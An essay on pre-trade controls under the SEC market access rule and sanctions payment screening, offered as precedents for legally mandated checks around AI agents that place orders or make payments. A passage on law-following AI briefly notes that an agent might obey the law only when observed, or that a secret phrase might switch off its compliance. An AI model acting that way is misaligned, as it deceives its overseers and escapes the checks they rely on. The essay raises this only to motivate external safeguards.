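# Pre-trade risk controls and sanctions screening as precedents for legally required checks around AI agents

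## What it means for the law to require a check around an actor

Most law prohibits an act and punishes people who commit it. In a few fields, the law also leads to an automated test that runs before a person's decision takes effect and can block a forbidden act whatever the person intended. Two of these tests have been in use long enough to study. Under a 2010 regulation known as the market access rule, US stockbrokers must test every order before it reaches an exchange. Banks and payment companies check the parties to a payment against official lists of people and firms that the law forbids them to deal with, which is called sanctions screening. Both are now relevant to AI because AI systems can place orders and make payments, and lawyers disagree about how much to rely on the training of those systems and how much on controls around them.

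On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed the figure into the field for index units instead of the field for money value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, later fined the firm, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened. The order system displayed warnings, and the trader overrode every one that could be dismissed. Two "hard blocks", limits that individual traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order, and further controls caught most of the rest. The trader cancelled the order fourteen minutes after placing it, by which time the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

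In September 2020 Archie McPhee, a gift seller in Seattle, released a glittery green ornament shaped like a tardigrade, a microscopic animal. Some customers who tried to buy it through PayPal got an error message. Vice's *PayPal Is Stalling Cute Tardigrade Merch* traced the problem to Tardigrade Limited, a company on the US sanctions list that the Balkan arms dealer Slobodan Tesic had used to export weapons. PayPal sent payments to manual review just for containing the word "tardigrade", saying they "may potentially violate US sanction laws", according to Techdirt's *PayPal Blocks Purchases Of Tardigrade Merchandise For Potentially Violating US Sanctions Laws*. Another seller had already renamed its tardigrade pin "water bear" because PayPal was holding its money.

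The software acted without anyone first having to establish that the trader had made a mistake or that the shoppers had done nothing wrong.

### Orders, payments and lists

An exchange is a market where orders to buy and sell shares and other securities meet. An alternative trading system does a similar job without the legal status of an exchange. Investors generally reach both through a broker that is a member or subscriber. Market access is the ability to send orders directly to either one. Each broker's orders carry an identifier. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted the market access rule, states that the broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier.

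By 2010 many brokers were lending their identifiers to customers, such as hedge funds, that wanted to trade quickly. Some of those customers' orders still ran through the broker's own systems, while others went straight to the exchange. The industry called it "naked" access when nobody checked the orders on the way. The broker could then be responsible for trades it did not know about and could not stop. The new rule ended naked access by requiring pre-trade controls, which are checks that can stop an order before it enters the market.

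Payments have a similar structure. A customer instructs a bank, which sends a message containing the two parties' names, their accounts and the amount to the recipient's bank, sometimes through other banks. The money moves as each bank acts on the message, so any bank along the route can stop the payment by not acting. PayPal is in a similar position between its own account holders.

Governments publish the lists. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions and publishes the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. US firms may not deal with anyone on it and must freeze, or "block", any property of a listed party that comes into their possession. Screening software looks for those names. It can produce a false positive, stopping a lawful action such as the purchase of an ornament, or a false negative, letting an unlawful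 action through.

### What counts as a mandated check

A mandated check is an automated test of a proposed action, run before the action takes effect, that exists because of a legal rule or legal liability. The gatekeeper is the party that operates the check and is legally responsible for it, usually a broker or a bank. A supervisor's signature does not qualify because it is not automated, and neither does a spending limit that a company adopts only to protect its own money. PayPal's filter qualifies even though a person reviewed the payments afterwards, because software did the testing and the payments were held during the review. The warnings on the Citigroup trader's screen are a weaker case because, although they tested the order in time, the trader who had made the mistake could dismiss them.

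The most familiar of the law's older tools for the same ends is a prohibition enforced afterwards. Under laws against fraud and market manipulation, a forbidden trade can still go through, and investigators, prosecutors or injured parties deal with it later. This works tolerably when the harm builds slowly and the culprit can pay for it, but in automated markets harm may build very fast. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

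A duty to monitor and report comes closer to a mandated check, and firms often run the two side by side, but a suspicious trade still goes through while the firm reviews it. Citigroup's London broker provides another example, having received a separate penalty of £12.6 million in August 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) bases the penalty partly on the surveillance duty in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, citing "significant gaps" in the firm's arrangements for detecting suspicious trading. Better surveillance would have given the regulator more information about possible abuse, but it would not have stopped an order.

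A licence applies even earlier, and to the actor rather than to each action. An examiner decides that somebody is fit to drive, and nobody then tests each turn of the wheel. A pre-trade control, by contrast, applies to every order and does not judge the sender's general fitness. Actual regimes use several tools at once. Brokers must register before they can trade, and the market access rule adds surveillance to its pre-trade controls by requiring that staff receive reports of completed trades immediately.

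### A duty to have controls, and liability for the result

The market access rule creates a control duty, an obligation to have controls "reasonably designed" to keep certain orders out of the market. A broker can therefore break the rule even if no bad order gets through, and a bad order that gets past a well-designed control does not by itself prove a breach. UK rules led to the same kind of case against Citigroup. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million for the state of its controls, rather than for the trader's typing error that exposed them. For instance, the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

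US sanctions law reaches a similar result in a different way. OFAC's published guidance entry *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* states that there is "no legal or regulatory requirement to use software or to scan." The law forbids doing business with a target or failing to block its property, whatever the amount. OFAC (2002) likewise said that no single compliance programme suits every institution and that the basic requirement is that institutions not violate the law.

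Liability for that result can be strict, meaning it does not depend on knowledge, intent or carelessness. Under OFAC guidance quoted in *OFAC FAQ 65*, a critical commentary, a person may face civil penalties without knowing, or having reason to know, that a transaction was forbidden. A bank that handles many payments can realistically manage that risk only with software. Banks therefore install the filter because of the liability, even though no sanctions regulation requires anyone to do so.

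PayPal had been penalized for sanctions violations before the tardigrade case. Between October 2009 and April 2013, it processed 136 transactions, totaling $7,091.77, for an account registered to a person on OFAC's list. Its filter did not at first flag the account holder as a potential match. OFAC (2015) also faulted the company for failing, over several years, to screen payments while they were in process. According to Vice, PayPal paid $7.7 million for 486 violations in all. With that history, holding up a few ornaments was probably rational, because a missed match exposes the company to a penalty, while a false alarm mostly affects shoppers and small sellers.

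Control duties and liability for results overlap in practice. OFAC refers institutions to their own regulators on whether a particular programme is suitable, and a broker with excellent controls is still responsible for what happens under its identifier. But a regulator enforcing a control duty has to know what a good control looks like, while one enforcing liability for results only has to recognise the forbidden result, leaving the gatekeeper to work out how to prevent it.

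### AI agents and where their compliance sits

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, in pursuit of a goal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adopts a definition that stresses independent planning and direct action in virtual or physical environments. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a much more demanding definition, under which an agent can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as well as a human expert. They add that this is almost certainly too strict for a statute.

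Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives from Tardigrade Limited. The agent might look up the name and refuse to pay because its developer trained it to refuse illegal transactions. That would be model-level compliance, in which the model's trained dispositions keep its conduct lawful. If the agent instead sent the payment instruction, the bank's filter might hold it. That would be system-level compliance, in which controls around the actor keep its conduct lawful. A line in the agent's instructions telling it to obey sanctions law belongs at the model level, because it works only if the model is disposed to follow it. A separate program that tests each payment before release belongs at the system level, even if that program is itself an AI model.

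An agent's own judgment and an outside check can each catch problems the other misses. An agent that has read the whole correspondence with a supplier may have grounds for suspicion that no bank could find in a payment message. The bank's filter works the same way whether the agent is well trained, badly trained, or under orders from its user to pay regardless, but it does not affect anything the agent does without the bank. Testing also has to distinguish the agent from the system around it. The Lawfare proceedings separate evaluations of a model on its own from evaluations of a model inside a larger system, and an agent could fail the first kind and pass the second.

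Law-following AI is primarily a proposal about the model itself. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that seemed likely to benefit the principal. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and in some high-stakes settings an agent would have to be shown to follow the law before anyone could deploy it. They do not insist that agents obey every law. They give priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and they think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. In a shorter version, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they have no strong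 opinion on how to regulate agents that work for private parties.

Among the legal tools described above, the deployment requirement most resembles a licence, since the agent is examined in advance and then allowed to act. But the article's reasoning also leaves room for other kinds of check. Following the law "is a behavior", O'Keefe and colleagues write, and there may be several ways to produce it. They build on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that the design of a technology can make an undesired act difficult or impossible, with no need for punishment later. The usual example is the speed bump, which is in the road, outside the driver. O'Keefe and colleagues extend the idea from the surroundings to the actor, and a reader can accept that extension without rejecting controls in the surroundings. They also discuss outside controls, such as computer chips that would run only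 certified agents.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that it is difficult to design AI systems that reliably obey any given set of constraints written in ordinary language. An agent might obey the law only when observed, or a secret phrase might make it stop obeying. A gatekeeper's check does not depend on solving that problem, at least for the acts it covers, which is a practical reason to ask how much such controls could achieve.

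### The sense in which the actor is unconstrained

The actor behind a mandated check is unconstrained only in the narrow sense that the check does not depend on the actor's motives or internal workings. Staff guidance on the market access rule, the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), applies the controls to all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them from pre-programmed instructions. An order that people handle entirely by hand, on a paper ticket on the exchange floor, may go through manual controls, but automated controls are compulsory once any electronic system helps to execute it. When the SEC adopted the rule, it considered computer faults, human error and malicious acts. It was also concerned about brokers that relied only on a customer's assurance that suitable controls were in place.

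These actors are also subject to laws other than the one requiring the check. A trader who manipulates prices can go to prison, a broker can lose its registration, and someone who knowingly pays an arms dealer on the sanctions list commits an offence whether or not a filter flags the payment. An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, although the people who build and deploy it do. The track record of checks on brokers and banks therefore comes from settings where deterrence was also at work and most people were already trying to obey the law.

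## The market access rule: checks before an order reaches an exchange

The market access rule is Rule 15c3-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US statute on securities trading. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, adopted it that November and set a compliance date of July 2011. Under US law, only registered brokers can be members of an exchange, so a rule that binds brokers covers every order sent to an exchange. Some alternative trading systems also accept subscribers that are not brokers, and the draft rule did not cover those subscribers' orders. The final rule requires the system's operator to run the checks on those orders (SEC, 2010).

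### Trading under a broker's name

With direct market access, a customer's orders passed through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange. With sponsored access, they bypassed those systems, sometimes over connections run by a technology company. Naked access was sponsored access with no filter anywhere along the route.

Customers wanted the shorter route because trading firms were competing over milliseconds, and a check takes time. It also let them keep their strategies confidential and pay lower commissions. Brokers gained too, because exchanges give discounts for volume, and a broker could get a bigger discount by pooling many customers' trades under one identifier.

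The SEC cited press reports of figures from the consultancy Aite Group, which put sponsored access at half of US share trading and naked access, where orders went through without a pre-trade check, at 38%. Lime Brokerage, a firm that commented on the proposal, gave a range of 10% to 38% for naked access.

Errors had already caused damage. On 30 September 2008, mistaken orders from a single participant pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93%. In 2009 Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. On 6 May 2010, between the proposal and the final rule, US share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. The SEC used the episode to show how quickly a price shock can spread, but did not blame naked access for the fall. The speed of such shocks is also an argument for other remedies, such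 as the single-stock trading pauses that exchanges introduced the same year.

Exchanges had their own rules for brokers that lent their identifiers to customers, but those rules let a broker leave the controls to the customer. The SEC wanted one standard for every market, with checks done before the trade.

### A thousand orders a second

The SEC's example of a faulty algorithm that enters $720 million of orders in two minutes shows why the checks must happen before an order reaches an exchange. Each order is for an unremarkable $6,000, but 1,000 arrive every second. The loss would be smaller than $720 million, since some orders would never be filled and the broker could resell what it had bought at the market price. But a broker with $50 million of capital could by then have commitments of up to fourteen times that amount.

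Because every order is small, a limit on their running total would help, but a limit on the size of a single order would not. Suppose the broker allows this customer $10 million of exposure and counts each order in full as it arrives. The first 1,666 orders total $9,996,000, and the software rejects the next one less than two seconds after the fault begins. A check that closed the connection after 50 identical orders could act sooner, within a twentieth of a second, with $300,000 of orders in the market.

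The total has to include orders that have not yet traded. One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once those exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because exposure in electronic markets can build up too quickly for a check that comes after the trades. To accommodate firms whose strategies produce many orders but few trades, it does let a broker discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to trade, if the broker has a reasonable model and keeps checking its accuracy.

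### What each paragraph requires

Paragraph (a) defines market access broadly enough to include a broker's trading for its own account. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only sponsored access, where the danger seemed greatest. The SEC declined because a broker trading for itself can also exceed a limit or mistype a price. In 2014 SEC staff confirmed that the rule covers the continuous quotes of market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell.

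Paragraph (b) imposes a general duty on the broker to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It makes an exception for brokers that forward orders from one exchange to another to comply with Rule 611, which broadly prevents a market from trading at a worse price than another market is displaying. Those orders have just passed one broker's checks, so the forwarding broker need only look for errors. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, according to Markets Media's *SIFMA Statement on SEC's Proposed Amendments to Reg NMS* (2026). If the rule were rescinded, the exception for share orders would refer to a rule that no longer exists, although a parallel exception for options relies on a separate plan.

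To limit financial risk, paragraph (c)(1) requires the broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, with finer limits by sector or security where appropriate. The broker's software must reject any order that would exceed these limits. A broker can divide a customer's limit among several markets. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five markets gets $200,000 at each, and the broker cannot raise the limit at one market because the customer has not used its limit at another.

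The same paragraph requires checks for erroneous orders. These reject orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would not detect the mistake, but comparing the order's price with the current market price would.

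Paragraph (c)(2) deals with legal requirements:

- The broker must block an order that breaks a rule it can satisfy only before the order enters the market. An order sent during a trading halt is one case. Another is a short sale, in which a seller sells borrowed shares and generally has to locate shares to borrow beforehand.
- It must block orders in securities that the customer, or the broker itself, may not trade. A broker without the qualification to trade options, for instance, needs a control that stops it from entering options orders.
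- Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The SEC expected brokers to vet users, verify their identity and keep the equipment physically secure.
- The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

The list requires controls for complying with existing trading prohibitions and adds no new prohibitions. The required checks change as the underlying rules change.

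Paragraph (d) determines who controls these checks, and paragraph (e) sets out how the broker must maintain them. At least once a year, the broker must review its market access business and the effectiveness of its controls, following written procedures and recording the result. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several commenters proposed giving this duty to a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm. The SEC kept it with the chief executive, partly to make business and compliance staff deal with each other. The broker keeps the certificate in its records, where examiners can inspect it. The certificate covers the system as a whole and does not vouch for any particular order.

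### One order through the checks

Larch Capital, an invented hedge fund, has direct market access through a broker. Its algorithm generates an order to buy 4,000 shares of a company at up to $50.02 each, so the order is worth at most $200,080. The best available offer is $50.00 a share. The broker has set Larch's credit threshold at $10 million. Larch has already bought $6 million of shares that day and has $8 million of buy orders waiting. About a quarter of Larch's orders usually trade, so the broker counts waiting orders at 25% of their value.

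| Check | Broker's setting | Larch's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Approved accounts only | Comes from an approved account | Pass |
| Market rules | No orders during a halt | Stock is trading normally | Pass |
| Restricted securities | List of stocks Larch may not trade | Company is not on the list | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the best offer | 0.04% above it | Pass |
| Size | At most 20,000 shares and $1 million | 4,000 shares, $200,080 | Pass |
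| Duplicates | At most 10 identical orders a second | First of its kind | Pass |
| Credit | At most $10 million | Total rises to $8,050,020 | Pass |

The rule contains no numbers, so these settings are invented, as is the fund. The credit result depends heavily on how much the broker discounts waiting orders. If the broker counted them in full, Larch would already be at $14 million and the software would reject the order. If the broker's model underestimated how many waiting orders would trade, the threshold could be nearly useless, most likely on a turbulent day when many more orders trade than usual.

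If someone at Larch types two extra zeros, the order grows to 400,000 shares, worth just over $20 million, and fails both the size check and the credit check. If a fault makes the algorithm repeat the correct order, the duplicate check rejects the eleventh copy sent within one second. Without that check, the credit threshold would stop the fortieth copy, or an earlier one if some copies had already traded, because a completed purchase counts in full.

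### What software can decide before a trade

Suppose instead that Larch bids $49.95 for 4,000 shares it does not want. It hopes other traders will see the demand and raise their own bids, so that it can sell to them at a better price and cancel its order before anyone accepts it. This is spoofing, a form of illegal manipulation. The order passes every check in the table. It is unlawful because Larch plans to cancel it, and the order message does not include that plan.

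Evidence of spoofing usually comes from a pattern, such as large bids that repeatedly disappear just after the same customer sells. The SEC therefore left surveillance for fraud and manipulation until after the trade. The broker's surveillance staff must receive execution reports immediately but may examine them later, within a time that suits the circumstances. These reports cover only completed trades, so an investigator also needs the broker's order records to see cancelled bids.

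A pre-trade check for errors can infer something about a trader's intention from an order's price, size and repetition. Software cannot determine for certain whether a trader meant to buy 400,000 shares, since some investors do want that many. Guessing is tolerable because a trader who wants the shares can explain and try again, and one who made a mistake is glad of the interruption. A manipulator, however, wants to get past the check and can choose prices and sizes that look ordinary.

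Some forms of manipulation can be caught before an order reaches the exchange. In a wash trade, a customer trades with itself to create a false impression of activity. If both orders pass through one broker under the same account, software can detect the match and block one of them. The check fails if the customer uses two brokers, because neither broker sees both orders.

### Direct and exclusive control

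Paragraph (d) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control." The broker's staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and only the broker may decide to adjust them, so Larch has to ask the broker if it wants a higher threshold during the trading day. The SEC lets the broker buy its software from an independent company, pay that company to maintain it, or use filters that an exchange provides. The equipment can even be on the supplier's premises. But the broker has to investigate whether the controls work, and it can't rely only on a supplier's description of its own product, even if the supplier is an exchange.

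The customer and its affiliates may not supply the software. Before 2010, some brokers had accepted a customer's assurance that it had suitable controls. Such an assurance might well be honest, and Larch knows its strategy better than its broker does. One commenter argued that customers' technology could be as effective as anyone else's. The SEC agreed that some customers had sophisticated tools, and customers remain free to add stricter limits of their own.

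An assurance only describes Larch's controls on the day Larch gives it. A software update or a trader's decision to loosen a limit can make it false without the broker knowing. Larch also saves time on every order that skips a check, while the broker is responsible for the trades if Larch cannot pay. One commenter warned that the delay from independent software "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements, so the incentive to skip checks could be strong. The SEC objected that a customer with control of the checks would in effect be "policing itself". Southwest Securities had credit limits for the smaller broker that caused its loss, but they did not prevent the loss.

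By the same reasoning, the SEC said that a software company Larch does not own may still fail the independence test if it has a material business relationship with Larch, and that Larch's assurance of independence is not enough. SEC staff also said that a broker cannot hand control to another company in its corporate group merely because the two are related.

Paragraph (d)(1) makes one exception. Suppose Larch trades through a small broker, which reaches the exchange through a larger one. The large broker may see only a pooled account for all of the small broker's customers, so it cannot tell which of them is selling or which stocks each may not trade. The exception lets the large broker allocate specific regulatory checks to the small broker, by written contract and after a thorough investigation, if the small broker has better access to the customer's information and can run those checks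 more effectively. Restricted lists and surveillance for manipulation are typical candidates. Credit thresholds and checks for erroneous orders must stay with the large broker.

In 2014 the staff added that the small broker cannot take over these checks for trades on its own account, because it too would be checking itself. The large broker remains responsible in every case. It must keep reviewing how well the small broker performs the checks and end the arrangement if necessary. It cannot rely on a signed statement that the checks are in place, whether the statement comes from a registered broker or a hedge fund.

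### How a broker learns what is reasonable

The phrase "reasonably designed" leaves the details to the broker. The SEC expected a firm serving small investors to choose different controls from one serving high-speed traders, and most commenters who discussed the standard supported it. In 2014 guidance, SEC staff called the choice of a dollar threshold a matter of "reasonable business judgment". The broker should be ready to show why it chose the figure, how the figure limits its exposure and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate. A threshold of $10 million could be sensible for Larch but useless for a customer a hundred times smaller, so it is hard to see how the SEC could have written one number into the rule.

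The drawback is that a broker may learn that its judgment was unreasonable only when a regulator penalises it. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert (2021) called the rule's first decade a textbook case of "regulation by enforcement". They counted about $80 million in fines paid by brokers, and complained that regulators set out their expectations in settlements with individual firms, in speeches, and in conversations with lawyers during investigations. A settlement explains what one firm did wrong, and other firms have to work out from it what would have been good enough.

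Newman, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) had made a similar complaint earlier in *Recent regulatory developments provide some clarifications regarding the market access rule*. They found parts of the rule unclear even after the staff guidance and the settlement with Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software had flooded the market with orders in 2012. Both articles came from the law firm WilmerHale and Bashur worked on both, so they are not independent, and lawyers who advise brokers have a natural interest in clearer rules. But the dates support their complaint, since the staff guidance appeared in April 2014, nearly three years after the compliance date in the original release.

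Brokers now get more help from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises them under the SEC's oversight. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists faults its examiners found. Some brokers left certain order types, such as orders to trade at the closing price subject to a limit, out of their price checks. Some raised a customer's credit limit for the day without making sure it later returned to its old level. Others let an exchange set their thresholds, or ran separate systems without combining each customer's activity across them. Some could not document why their limits were reasonable.

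FINRA also describes practices it considers effective. A broker can compare an order with the stock's average daily trading volume, since 20,000 shares may be trivial for one company and several days' trading for another. When an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, the broker can compare each with the market price at the start of the series. If the broker used the latest price instead, each order could look normal even if together they moved the price a long way. For "soft" blocks, which staff can release, FINRA recommends written steps, a recorded reason for each release, and a review of those reasons by a separate supervisor.

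FINRA's annual report answers part of the complaint. A broker can learn from it which controls examiners look for and which shortcuts they reject, but not whether a 5% or a 15% price limit is reasonable for a thinly traded share. Bashur and Eckert had also asked for formal interpretations, from the SEC as well as from bodies like FINRA. The duties FINRA describes are the ones the SEC adopted in 2010.

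### Europe's list and the futures regulator's principles

The European Union wrote more of the detail into law. Its main statute on financial markets, MiFID II, regulates algorithmic trading, and technical standards called RTS 6 specify what firms must do. The US rule applies whether a person or a computer composes the order, but the scope of the EU regime depends on whether an algorithm determined any individual feature of the order other than where to send it. If so, the trading counts as algorithmic even where people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*.

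RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, requires a firm to have price limits, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and a cap on the number of messages it sends to a market. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm's system must disable the trading strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, as an emergency measure. MiFID II prohibits firms from giving customers direct electronic access without such controls, so naked access is unlawful in the EU too.

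A European firm therefore knows that it needs a cap on messages, whereas an American broker has to infer this from the general duty to stop erroneous orders. But RTS 6 leaves the firm to choose the cap, along with its price and size limits, so even under the more detailed rules the firm is uncertain what numbers to set.

Supervisors have also disagreed about pre-trade controls. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, examined firms' controls with those regulators. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the exercise as a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened on the morning of Citigroup's mistyped order. The resulting briefing, published in February 2026, lists pre-trade controls among the areas where supervisory practice had diverged (ESMA 2026). It also covers testing, outsourcing and, briefly, the use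 of AI in trading algorithms. The briefing is not binding, so eight years after RTS 6 took effect, European firms were also relying on informal guidance to learn part of what their regulators expected.

Regulation of US futures moved in the other direction. Rule 15c3-5 does not cover ordinary futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have made some automated traders register and required pre-trade controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It would also have required traders to keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Department of Justice to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to disclosing their most valuable secrets, and a narrower version in 2016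 did not end the dispute.

The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and instead adopted three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Separate CFTC rules already required clearing brokers, which guarantee their customers' trades, to screen orders against risk limits.

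The principles gave exchanges a duty that several brokers had wanted stock exchanges to have. In 2010 those brokers told the SEC that an exchange was the best place for some checks because it could treat every order on its market alike. The SEC replied that exchanges could add their own checks, but that the broker had to be responsible in the first instance.

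## Sanctions screening: checks before a payment is made

Unlike the market access rule, US sanctions law penalises prohibited dealings rather than poor controls. Until 2025, no federal statute required any firm to have a sanctions compliance programme, but banks screened payments anyway because they were strictly liable for violations.

Most of the legal authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. OFAC writes the regulations and imposes civil penalties.

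### Blocking and rejecting

Sanctions can apply to listed people and companies or to whole countries and regions. When a listed party has an interest in a payment, a US bank must block, or freeze, the money. If a payment is forbidden but no listed party has an interest in it, the bank must reject it, which means refusing to carry it out. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed by OFAC and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), illustrates rejection with the example of Iran, where US firms generally may not provide services to anyone, listed or not.

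Suppose a customer asks a US bank to send $8,000 to Dorel Tarkhovin, an invented businessman on OFAC's list. The bank must take the $8,000 and hold it in a blocked account that earns interest. If the customer instead wants to pay an unlisted engineer in Iran for design work, the bank refuses and the customer keeps the money. The bank must report either event to OFAC within 10 business days and keep its records for at least 10 years. Once a year, it must also report all the blocked property it holds.

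A bank therefore cannot protect itself by sending back every payment that looks suspicious. If it returns money it should have blocked, it has dealt in a listed party's property, which is itself a violation. Wrongly blocking a payment is harder on the customer than wrongly rejecting it, because the customer may have to ask OFAC to release the money instead of explaining and trying again.

### How a compliance programme affects the penalty

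A firm can owe a penalty under strict liability, but its conduct affects the amount. OFAC set out what it looks for in a 2019 framework, which "strongly encourages" firms to have a compliance programme and describes five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training. Screening software is one of the internal controls, and OFAC expects firms that use it to set it up for their own risks and test it routinely.

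If a firm with an effective programme commits a violation, OFAC may reduce the penalty because the programme existed, and reduce it again if the programme led the firm to fix the problem. OFAC may also consider the programme when deciding whether the case was "egregious". It often counts the lack of a programme against a firm.

The decision about egregiousness can matter more than any discount. OFAC's enforcement guidelines set a starting penalty according to whether the case was egregious and whether the firm reported the violation itself. Under the maximum that applied in 2025, which was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, the starting penalties for one forbidden payment of $8,000 were:

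| | Firm reported it | Firm did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Egregious | $188,850 | $377,700 |

OFAC then adjusts the figure based on eleven factors, including the firm's compliance programme. If OFAC finds the case egregious, it multiplies the starting penalty by 47 if the firm reported the violation and by 38 if it did not. These amounts are for a single payment, and a fault in screening software can let through hundreds.

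The discounts make the regime less severe than the term "strict liability" suggests. Under the guidelines, a good filter can reduce a firm's penalty even when it fails to stop a violation. If OFAC penalised careful and careless firms equally for each violation, firms would still want to prevent violations, but a good filter would not reduce the penalty for those it missed.

The guidance does little to discourage false alarms like PayPal's. The 2019 framework ends with a list of ten causes of past violations, none of which is an overcautious filter. The faults it lists in screening software all cause the software to miss matches. Examples include failing to load updates to the sanctions list and failing to recognize "Habana" as a spelling of Havana. A bank's only reasons to stop fewer payments are the cost of reviewing them and the risk of losing customers.

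### New York's filtering rule

Federal bank examiners also press banks to screen, and their shared manual describes a written sanctions programme as sound banking practice. New York State went further in 2017, when Part 504 of its Department of Financial Services regulations took effect and made a filtering programme a legal requirement. The rule covers banks chartered in New York, the New York branches of many foreign banks, and state-licensed money transmitters and cheque cashers. Many foreign banks clear dollar payments through their New York branches, so the rule affects far more than local banking.

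Part 504 requires two separate systems. One monitors completed transactions for signs of money laundering. The other, the filter, must be "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC's sanctions prohibit. The market access rule makes a similar division and also uses the phrase "reasonably designed".

The regulation also requires a bank to base its filter on an assessment of its own risks and to test it from end to end, before and after putting it into use. The tests must cover the input data, the name-matching logic and the alert threshold. The bank must keep analysing whether those settings still suit its risks, and must document what the system is intended to do. Part 504 does not prescribe a technology and permits a manual filter, although that would be impractical for a bank that handles thousands of payments an hour.

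By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify to the department that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complied in the previous calendar year. A broker only has to keep its equivalent certificate on file. The department's 2015 proposal would have exposed an officer who filed an incorrect certificate to criminal penalties. The final rule dropped that wording after banks objected, and lets the board sign instead of one individual.

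A New York bank is therefore under a control duty to the state as well as being liable to OFAC for the result.

### From a name on a list to a decision

Suppose the customer's $8,000 payment reaches the bank with the recipient's name written as "TARHOVIN, Doril", while the sanctions list spells it "Dorel Tarkhovin". A search for identical text would find nothing, so the software works through several steps.

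The bank first loads the list. An entry usually contains a name and any known aliases, and often a date of birth, a nationality, passport numbers and addresses. OFAC labels some aliases "weak" because they are too common or too vague to search for, and it does not expect firms to screen for them. The list can change on any day, so the bank has to reload it promptly. The law firm Akin Gump (2019) advised clients to screen the identifier codes that banks use in payment messages as well as names, since a code can reveal a listed bank.

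The software then normalises both names, which means putting them into a common form. It changes capitals to lower case, removes the comma and puts the words in alphabetical order. The two names become "dorel tarkhovin" and "doril tarhovin". Names from other alphabets need another step, because one Arabic or Russian name may have several accepted spellings in Latin letters.

Next the software calculates a similarity score. One simple method counts the fewest single-character changes that turn one name into the other. Here there are two: replace the "e" in "dorel" with an "i", and delete the "k" from "tarkhovin". The longer name has 15 characters, including the space. The score is

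1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name) = 1 − 2/15 = 0.867,

or about 87%. If the bank has set its threshold at 85%, the software holds the payment and creates an alert.

The bank could set the threshold higher or lower, but no setting would be right for every payment. Two more invented payments show why:

| Name in the payment | Actual recipient | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doril Tarhovin | The listed man | 2 | 87% |
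| Dora Tarkovin | A shopkeeper with no connection to him | 3 | 80% |
| D. Tarkhovin | The listed man | 4 | 73% |

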